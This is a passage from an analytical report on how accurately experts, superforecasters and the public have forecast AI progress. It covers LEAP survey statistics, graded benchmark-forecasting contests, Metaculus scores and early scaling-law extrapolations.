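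They used the Mann-Whitney test. It amounts to matching every member of one group with every member of the other and counting how often each side gave the higher forecast. A related measure, Cliff's δ, gives the size of the gap:

δ = (share of pairs in which the first group's member is higher) − (share in which the second group's member is higher)

A δ of zero means neither group tends to be higher. A δ of 0.26 means that, ignoring ties, a member of the first group is higher in 63% of pairs and lower in 37%.

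Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) differed significantly at the 5% level. Murphy and colleagues say this is similar to what chance would produce, and conclude that the expert groups largely expect the same future. They note that this is hard to reconcile with the popular idea that AI company employees are optimists and economists are sceptics.

Chance alone would produce about 20 differences in 408 comparisons, and 32 were observed. If the comparisons were independent, that excess would be more than two and a half standard deviations, which would be good evidence that some groups really did disagree. But they are far from independent, because someone who expects AI to use a great deal of electricity in 2027 will also expect it to in 2030, and a person's low and high estimates tend to move together. If the 408 comparisons contain only as much information as 42 independent ones (14 questions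 times the three separate contrasts that four groups allow), the observed rate of 7.8% is less than one standard deviation above the 5% expected by chance. The authors' reading is therefore reasonable, but it depends on how much the comparisons overlap.

Only 68 of the 408 comparisons are between industry and computer science. The other 340 are between other pairs, such as economists and policy staff, and the total of 32 doesn't show which pairs disagreed.

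A small sample can also easily miss a real gap. The standard error of δ for groups of size n and m is roughly √((n + m + 1) / 3nm), which is 0.094 for two groups of 76. The table gives estimates, based on this formula, of how often the test would detect a gap between industry and academic respondents as large as those Murphy and colleagues measured between other groups. The last column gives the same estimates for the 20 employees of the five leading companies and the 41 computer science professors, a comparison closer to the usual argument about insiders and outsiders.

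| If the gap were as large as the one between | δ | 76 industry, 76 computer scientists | 20 leading-company staff, 41 professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| experts and superforecasters, overall | 0.10 | 18% | 9% |
| experts and the public, overall | 0.16 | 40% | 17% |
| experts and the public, on self-driving taxis in 2030 | 0.26 | 79% | 37% |
| experts and superforecasters, on self-driving taxis in 2030 | 0.37 | 98% | 64% |

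The real chances are somewhat lower, because not everyone answered every survey. Expert completions fell by 23% between the first and the second.

These figures show roughly how big a difference LEAP rules out. If industry respondents were higher than computer scientists by 0.26 on every forecast, about 54 of that pair's 68 comparisons should have been significant. Murphy and colleagues found only 32 significant differences across all six pairs, so a gap that large on every forecast is very unlikely. A uniform gap of 0.16 would produce about 27 significant differences in this pair, plus 17 by chance in the other five, for a total of 44. That is somewhat unlikely, but hard to exclude because the comparisons overlap. A uniform gap of 0.10 would give a total of about 29, close to what they found.

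LEAP's count would therefore look much the same if industry respondents were more optimistic than computer scientists by about as much as experts are more optimistic than superforecasters. Chance explains the count about as well, so it isn't evidence for such a gap. The count also provides almost no information about the 20 people at the leading companies, because the test could miss a large difference between their answers and the professors'.

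### From similar forecasts to similar scores

Even without outcomes, LEAP supports an inference about accuracy, because a forecast's score depends only on the forecast and on what happens. If the industry and academic medians on a question are close, their scores will be close whatever happens. The Brier scores of two probabilities can differ by at most twice the difference between the probabilities. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, the two errors can differ by no more than the forecasts do.

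LEAP asked respondents for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by each of several dates. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, only one of which had been solved by 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance for 2030, and the expert groups gave similar answers. If one sector's median were 20% and the other's 22%, their Brier scores would be 0.64 and 0.61 if the event happened, and 0.04 and 0.05 if it didn't. Even a hundred questions like this would not show which sector was more accurate, because the scores would differ so little.

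Individual experts differed widely on the same question, with a quarter saying 10% or less and another quarter saying 50% or more. If AI does help to solve one by 2030, a forecaster who said 10% will score 0.81 and a forecaster who said 50% will score 0.25. If it does not, they will score 0.01 and 0.25. Across all questions where respondents gave a range, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in Murphy and colleagues' pooled forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. Some members of the panel will therefore be much more accurate than others, at least on any given set of questions, but knowing which sector they work in would be of little help in identifying them beforehand.

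Similar medians don't guarantee that the typical individual is equally accurate in both sectors. If everyone in one sector says 20%, while half of the other sector says 5% and half says 35%, both medians are 20% and the pooled forecasts score the same. But individuals in the divided sector score worse on average by 0.0225, the variance of their forecasts, whether or not the event happens. The Mann-Whitney test is poor at detecting this difference because it mainly picks up whether one group's forecasts tend to be higher. The average individual score is more relevant to a government that consults a single adviser, while the pooled score is more relevant if it consults a panel.

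The inference also depends on how large a disagreement the test could have missed. The median expert thought that self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, and the median member of the public said 12%, which is the gap of 0.26 in the table. If the true figure is 10%, the expert forecast will be wrong by ten percentage points and the public forecast by two. If industry and computer scientists differed by as much as experts and the public did on this question, the test would miss the difference about one time in five. LEAP therefore makes a large difference in accuracy across many questions unlikely, but real differences on particular questions are still possible.

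Private knowledge and financial incentives are the two reasons for expecting industry and academic forecasts to differ. If either had a strong effect on ordinary industry employees, their forecasts should have differed substantially from those of academics, but in LEAP they didn't differ much. The effects could still be present among the 20 employees of leading companies, or they could partly cancel each other out. The clearer contrast in LEAP is between the panel as a whole and the heads of AI companies, who expected much faster progress.

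### LEAP forecasts that events have already tested

Few LEAP questions have reached their deadlines, but some forecasts have already proved too low. In the fourth survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

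The question runs to the end of 2026, and the benchmark's maintainers sometimes change its problems, so later models might score lower on a harder set. The Forecasting Research Institute says the question will still resolve at 33% or more, which means the best score so far stands. The median expert's forecast for 2026 will therefore be at least 19 percentage points too low.

The set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post. When the panel answered, each of the top four models had solved just one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so the experts were off by about three. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, which makes the error look larger than it is. The forecast was still clearly too low, but it is one observation about a small test,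 and the institute's post does not break the answers down by sector.

The forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026 came from the eighth survey. Superforecasters gave a median of 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours, compared with the experts' 3.4. The Mythos preview had already passed the public's forecast in May, and the experts' forecast was only about 10% above the new record. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so a few people may have answered after seeing the new figure.

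The same survey asked when a model would manage tasks of eight hours or more at 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert gave even odds of this happening in 2030 or earlier, compared with 2028 for the median superforecaster and 2037 for the median member of the public. One panelist in an earlier survey had interpreted METR's results as a four- to tenfold improvement every year, and Murphy and colleagues thought the true rate was probably in that range. At fourfold a year, the task length would grow from 3.1 hours in May 2026 to eight hours in early 2027. The experts must have either expected a sharp slowdown or not worked out what the trend implied.

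How these questions resolve depends on METR's schedule as well as on the models. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, because its capacity is limited, it may measure a model some time after release or not at all. If METR doesn't measure the strongest models of late 2026 until January, the official answer will be lower than what AI could do at the end of the year. An expert who forecast 3.4 hours could then score well only because the measurements were late.

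FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems in four tiers, has moved furthest. A doctoral student might spend several days on one problem. In the first LEAP survey, the median expert expected the best model to score 75% by the end of 2030, while the public expected 50%. Murphy and colleagues defined saturation as a score of at least 90% on Tiers 1–3, and 23% of experts had a median forecast that high. When the paper appeared in November 2025, the record had been 29% since August. Some forecasters who gave low numbers had argued that the fastest progress was over.

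Less than a year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest tier, and the benchmark's maintainer, Epoch AI, declared that tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). LEAP's definition of saturation covers only Tiers 1–3, so this result does not show that FrontierMath is saturated in LEAP's sense, but a model that solved nearly all the hardest problems could presumably solve nine-tenths of the easier ones. Epoch AI had also updated the benchmark in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of all its problems. On the earlier version, which LEAP's respondents saw, a model might have answered every problem correctly and still scored below 90%.

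In the ninth survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this did not count because the models were already public and the rule requires a restriction on the initial release. The question therefore remains open, although forecasters who expected governments to step in quickly were right about their willingness to act.

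Forecasters can also disagree because they read the same rule differently, which explains part of the wide spread in answers to the Millennium Prize question. People with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful speeding-up of the work as substantial assistance. People with low forecasts tended to read the rule more strictly, and one noted that it required a contribution that was likely impossible without AI. Several also thought the early dates almost impossible because the prize committee waits at least two years after publication, though this delay matters only if the prize itself has to be awarded.

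Some LEAP questions resolve by a vote of the panel. For example, respondents forecast what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert answered 23%. Murphy and colleagues at first reported this as a 23% chance of the scenario, wording the institute later corrected. A forecast share of a vote is not a probability, since someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is also certain that it will lose the vote. Such questions measure how well experts predict each other's opinions, so they are a poor test of which sector understands AI better.

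Even figures from outside sources can be revised after respondents make their forecasts. The institute told respondents that generative AI assisted about 2% of US work hours, based on an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues adopted its midpoint, 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% for 2030 was therefore nine times the figure respondents saw, but only a little over four times the revised one. Murphy and colleagues also dropped a question on the use of AI in school lessons because many respondents had misunderstood it.

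Most of the capability results so far suggest that LEAP's panel was too cautious. But results that arrive before a deadline favour forecasters who expected fast progress, so any overestimates by the panel will mostly appear later. Its 2030 forecasts for self-driving taxis, AI investment and AI-assisted work are more likely to be too high than its capability forecasts, because they depend on companies and regulators as well as on models.

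### Changes of mind and missing accuracy scores

The eighth survey repeated a question from the first, on how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. The scale runs up to 10, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Of the people who answered both times, about nine months apart, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast. Their averages rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17. Gaps between industry and academia could be just as temporary, and anyone comparing industry's answers from one year with academia's from the next could mistake a change over time for a difference between sectors.

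The ninth survey, from May and June 2026, covered catastrophic risk, which the Forecasting Research Institute defined as an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. These forecasts can't be compared directly with the 5% from the 2023 survey, because they are conditional on a scenario and use a lower threshold than extinction. The institute's summary doesn't give separate figures for industry and academic experts.

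No one has yet published a test of whether LEAP's industry respondents have been more accurate than its academics. Murphy and colleagues say they intend to compare the groups' accuracy as questions resolve, and they collect all the data they would need, namely dated forecasts from named categories of people on identical questions. But their paper came too early to include such scores, and the Forecasting Research Institute's summaries of the fourth, eighth and ninth surveys don't include any. The institute has published scores for its 2022 forecasting tournament, which compared experts in each subject with superforecasters. Both groups had underestimated how well language models would do on three benchmarks.

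## Forecasting contests on language model benchmarks

The 2022 tournament is one of several contests whose organisers collected benchmark forecasts and later graded them. Each organiser either compared AI experts with generalist forecasters or graded one crowd as a whole, so none of the results directly compares industry with academia. The results show how large the errors in careful public forecasts were and whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Either sector's record has to be judged against those errors.

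### Steinhardt's contest and its 2023 sequel

Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley commissioned the first contest in August 2021 from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best score that would be reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level. The third benchmark tested video recognition, and the fourth tested whether image classifiers withstand pictures altered to fool them.

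| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The MATH result came from Google's Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50%. Steinhardt (2022) noted in *AI forecasting one year in* that this result came out on the day the question closed. If Google had published a day later, the official answer would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high instead of too low.

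Low pay and software limits may partly explain the forecasters' misses. The average payout was only about $20 per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his own predictions, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a separate forecast of MATH in 2026, with no limit on the range. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, meaning the group had given only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score in 2026.

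Steinhardt suspected that the median machine learning researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters. He had been surprised that the forecasters expected models to score more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. When his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But no sample of researchers had registered forecasts, so his suspicion was a guess.

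On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that these fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so he had been slightly too high on MATH and somewhat too low on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month and could have read his public reasoning, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. The MATH result had also already passed earlier forecasts for 2025. It was above the 52% that Hypermind's original forecasters expected and more than double the 30% that Alexander Wei had forecast as a doctoral student.

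Steinhardt was also right mostly for the right reasons. He had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and estimated roughly how much each would add, and most of them contributed. His main omission was that larger models would also train on more data.

Sarma and colleagues cite these contests as evidence that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated benchmark progress. That is fair for 2022 but too strong for 2023, when one expert and one crowd were close on both benchmarks. Steinhardt offered two reasons why the experts improved: those who volunteer forecasts may be better forecasters, and people take more care over a written probability than over a casual remark. The second reason matters when comparing industry with academia, because many of the best-known industry predictions are interview remarks, while many academic ones are survey answers.

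One reader commented on the 2023 post that he had entered both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament but skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public. Another reader replied that prediction markets should encourage insider trading, and the first answered that OpenAI's employees and testing partners had a duty to keep such results secret. Contest scores understate what industry knew if insiders abstain, and partly measure access to unpublished results if they take part.

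Other readers disagreed about whether results obtained by running code counted. A paper published after the June deadline reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. One of the people who had collected the human scores for comparison objected that the human test-takers had worked without calculators, and that code turns many contest problems into a search through a thousand possible answers. Another reader found no restriction on such tools in the wording of Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), which drew 60 forecasters, closed in June 2025 and was scheduled to resolve that August.

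### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Four of the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 concerned AI test results, including one about QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. The last row shows the logarithmic score calculated from those probabilities, in which 0 is perfect.

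| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU result | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY result | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| Mean logarithmic score | −1.55 | −2.60 |

The difference of 1.04 means that, on a typical question, the experts gave the outcome about 2.8 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplied across four independent questions, that would be a factor of 65 in the experts' favour, but these questions weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all four results.

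The 24.6% figure presumably reflects, for a benchmark, the chance the group gave to a score at least as high as the real one. For the Olympiad, it reflects the chance the group gave to gold by that date. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, with an average of 50% and a mean logarithmic score of −1, so 24.6% does not mean the group was nearly always wrong. If the four questions had been independent, a calibrated forecaster would do as badly as the experts about 13% of the time, but as badly as the superforecasters less than 1% of the time. The superforecasters clearly expected too little progress, while the evidence that the experts did is weaker.

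Some of the difference came from how quickly each group took account of new results. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only a few points above what Minerva had just scored. Steinhardt thought they had missed the result or run out of time. The superforecasters had raised their forecasts by the final stage, when at least one participant cited Steinhardt's first contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again. The experts' final median was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's own forecast.

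Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The results on the climate questions suggest one reason why the experts' lead on AI disappeared in the overall scores. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts forecast that 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would be captured from the air, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both subjects, the experts expected faster progress in their own technology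 than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI scores may therefore owe as much to general optimism about technology as to special understanding of language models. The same doubt would apply if industry researchers forecast more accurately than academics on benchmarks that all rose quickly.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the fact that many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. For the MATH benchmark, however, predicting no change would have been a terrible forecast. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the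 no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm. Accuracy on the 38 questions was unrelated to how much existential risk a participant expected.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

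The AI Digest, a website and newsletter that follows AI progress, ran a larger and more recent contest. Around the end of 2024, it began asking people to forecast benchmark scores and some of AI's effects for the end of 2025. The 421 respondents came mostly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, which published an analysis with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes them as fairly junior. Seventy-three percent of them reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of that group had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, far earlier than the median in the surveys of published researchers.

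OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which changed three of the starting scores. The table gives the later values in brackets. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code supplied at the start and 1 matches human experts.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
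| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much better than the ones from 2021, but the near-perfect FrontierMath median was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. Pooling the two groups happened to produce a median close to the result.

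The forecasters' largest benchmark miss was on Cybench. Some respondents said the tasks were hard but didn't look at the trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because evidence of hacking ability would attract scrutiny. Employees of those companies should have had an advantage in predicting this.

The forecasters' only clear overestimate was for SWE-bench Verified, and faulty problems in the benchmark may have caused it. Epoch AI doubted that such problems had kept scores near 80%, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5–10%. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model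 that solved every problem correctly might therefore have scored only about 84%, so the median forecast of 88% might have been unattainable.

Measurement problems affected other results too. The final RE-Bench score covers five of the seven tasks and comes from Gemini 3 Pro, although Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. For FrontierMath, OpenAI measured the starting figure of 24% itself, but the final figure came from Epoch AI, which had measured o3 at 18.7%.

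Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. OpenAI's 2023 preparedness framework had four levels: low, medium, high and critical.

| Risk area | Change | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
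| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The average Brier score on the three questions that resolved is 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by answering 50% each time. Three questions can't establish much, but the reasons for the miss on the biological and chemical question are informative. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to devise a truly new threat. They also didn't expect models to reach the high level by the other route, giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5.2 seems to have done that. Respondents were also forecasting OpenAI's decisions, since the company rates its own models and can rewrite the framework, as it did for persuasion.

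The largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, for which the median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI considered two possible reasons for the low forecasts. First, some respondents may have forecast total revenue for the year, which would be lower than the annualised rate at the end of it, but only two of the 33 written explanations clearly did so. Second, the starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Even from the corrected figure, the two- to threefold growth that many respondents expected would have produced at most $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

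These respondents were probably more bullish about AI than almost any other group, and they still forecast only about half the actual revenue. But they overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

About a third of respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, but only 58% did on revenue. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but were no more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, forecasters who expected faster progress were more accurate.

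The AI Digest has since opened a 2026 edition, with final grades due at the end of the year. At the 2025 Olympiad, the gold-medal models all failed the hardest problem. *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster's mid-year review of their own predictions, listed solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad as a low-end milestone for mathematics. Several systems met it that July with perfect scores of 42 out of 42. A high-end milestone, making a first-rate ten-hour text adventure game from a one-paragraph prompt, remained unmet.

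### AI questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has a longer record than any single contest. In 2023 Metaculus graded all the AI questions on its site that had resolved. There were 64 yes-or-no questions, with forecasts from 2,052 users, and 88 about quantities or dates, with forecasts from 1,114. For the second kind it used the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to a whole distribution:

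CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the answer will be x or less, and H(x) is 0 when x is below the true answer and 1 otherwise. When the permitted range is rescaled to 0–1, the CRPS is the average Brier score over all questions of the form "will the answer be x or less?", so lower is better.

| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Quantities and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
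| Median of the community | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus's weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The weighted forecast gives more influence to users with good records and pushes the result away from 50%. Metaculus published these scores partly to answer a critic who had called its AI forecasts close to chance, based on a smaller sample with a Brier score of 0.237. It showed by simulation that, even if the community's probabilities had been perfectly calibrated, the score would have been worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This rebuts the claim that forecasters were guessing, but Metaculus used very weak baselines, which assigned 50% to every yes-or-no question and equal probability to every value in the permitted range. Comparing the forecasts with a trend line would have been a more serious test.

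In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI progress, and it later published an analysis of the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. Metaculus's crowd forecasts showed no overall bias toward expecting too much or too little, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. They were also slightly too high for economic indicators, though chance could explain that.

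The overestimates may be weak evidence about AI itself. The computing questions included the total power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, most of which run numerical simulations rather than train models. Counts of new papers over six months depend heavily on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the analysis provides little evidence about the period since.

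Despite the prize money, these forecasts scored below the Metaculus average. Their average logarithmic score, on a scale where a uniform guess gets 0 and higher is better, was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions about quantities on Metaculus. A smaller tournament in 2019 and 2020, whose entrants were a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.77, and its forecasts showed no sign of bias. But it had only 11 questions about quantities, and they were different questions, so the higher score isn't good evidence that the experts improved the forecasts.

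### The direction of the errors and the missing employers

Forecasts of language model benchmarks have mostly been too low since 2021, but the size of the error has varied. Hypermind's crowd forecast was 38 percentage points too low on MATH in 2022. For 2025, forecasts by the AI Digest's respondents were within a percentage point on FrontierMath and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters may have learned from earlier surprises, or the AI Digest may have attracted people who expected more progress. The improvement hasn't been general, since forecasts that LEAP's experts made in late 2025 were far too low on programming.

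Some of these surprises also count in more than one contest. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament both used MATH and MMLU, so the results of Minerva and GPT-4 count against the forecasters in both. On other subjects, such as altered images, computing power and public concern, forecasters often expected more change than occurred, so someone who always bet on rapid change would have done well on language model benchmarks but badly on many other questions.

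None of the published summaries breaks the scores down by employer. The tournament's organisers sorted people into superforecasters and subject experts, and the expert group can include professors as well as engineers at AI companies. The AI Digest's figure for "professional or academic experience" combines industry and academia in a single answer. Steinhardt described his Hypermind entrants only as a group.

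Metaculus offers the best chance of a re-analysis. A reader asked for the data behind its 2023 analysis, noting that the company had a conflict of interest in grading itself, and a Metaculus researcher pointed to a public interface for downloading forecasts. A researcher could try to match users to the job they held at the time of each forecast, though people who forecast under pseudonyms would be hard to place. The AI Digest also has a public leaderboard, but only ten of its questions resolved. If the standard deviation of paired differences is 0.15, as assumed earlier, a researcher would need a gap of about 0.13 in Brier score between the sectors to detect it reliably with ten questions, but only about 0.03 with Metaculus's 152, provided that enough people from both sectors had answered each one.

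Future contests could separate industry forecasts from academic ones by recording each entrant's employer at the time of the forecast. Sarma and colleagues call for frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate calibration records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. But these categories would again group industry and academic researchers together.

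## Predictions about the returns to scaling

People who predict the returns to scaling often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that a model's error at predicting text, called its loss, keeps falling as computing power grows. The second is that test scores rise as loss falls. The third is that enough scaling will produce general intelligence, meaning a machine that can do whatever people can do. Loss could keep falling without test scores improving, and test scores could rise without scaling producing general intelligence.

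### A worked extrapolation

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted curves to the results. For a developer who divides computing power well between model size and training, they found:

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss and C is the computing power in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The formula gives these values:

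| Computing power (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 14.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 6.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 3.8 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the predicted loss by 11%, so halving the loss takes a millionfold increase.

Scaling laws usually include a floor below which the loss cannot fall. This formula has none, although Kaplan and colleagues said the curve would have to flatten. A curve with a floor of 1.5 can match the formula at 1 and 1,000 petaflop/s-days but give a loss of 1.63 instead of 1.33 at a million, so small runs may not show which curve is right. For reasons like this, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

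### Computing power fell behind its trend

In "AI and Compute" (2018), OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. It repeated this finding in a 2019 addendum. OpenAI gave reasons why the trend could last for "several more years" and warned against confidence that it would stop soon.

The compute used in the largest training runs did not keep doubling every 3.4 months. By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from October 2017, took about 1,700 petaflop/s-days to train. Four more years of growth at that rate would have produced runs about 18,000 times as large. Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the largest language models of October 2021, had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, it took about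 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or about six times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaGo Zero was an unusually large run for its time, which exaggerates the slowdown. Over the whole period from 2012 to mid-2021, the doubling time was about six months. More recently, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* found that the electrical power needed by OpenAI's chips had tripled every year, doubling every seven and a half months. Newer chips do more work per watt, so their total computing power has probably grown faster, though this figure covers all of the company's chips rather than its largest training run.

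OpenAI's own cost figures showed that the trend would have to end fairly soon. The company thought the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars and put the world's hardware budget at $1 trillion a year. If spending grew tenfold each year and prices stayed the same, it would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion in a little over five years. Cheaper chips could have postponed the limit, but probably not by many years.

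As a forecast, the 3.4-month trend was a large overestimate, although OpenAI hedged it so heavily that it barely counts as one. It also covered only how much computing power developers would use, not how well the resulting models would perform. Someone who extended the trend from AlphaGo Zero to late 2021 and put the result into Kaplan's formula would have expected a loss about a third lower than the formula gives for Megatron-Turing NLG. That prediction would have been too low even if the formula were exactly right.

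### Loss

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) predicted that larger models would perform better and need less data to reach a given loss. It recommended that a developer with ten times the computing power make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much data. This counts as an industry forecast because nine of the paper's ten authors worked only at OpenAI, and the tenth, Kaplan, listed affiliations with both OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University.

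*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Kaplan and colleagues' advice to favour model size looks odd given their own scaling exponents. Doubling the data lowered the loss by about 6%, while doubling the number of parameters lowered it by about 5%. They still favoured size because their larger models learned more from each token.

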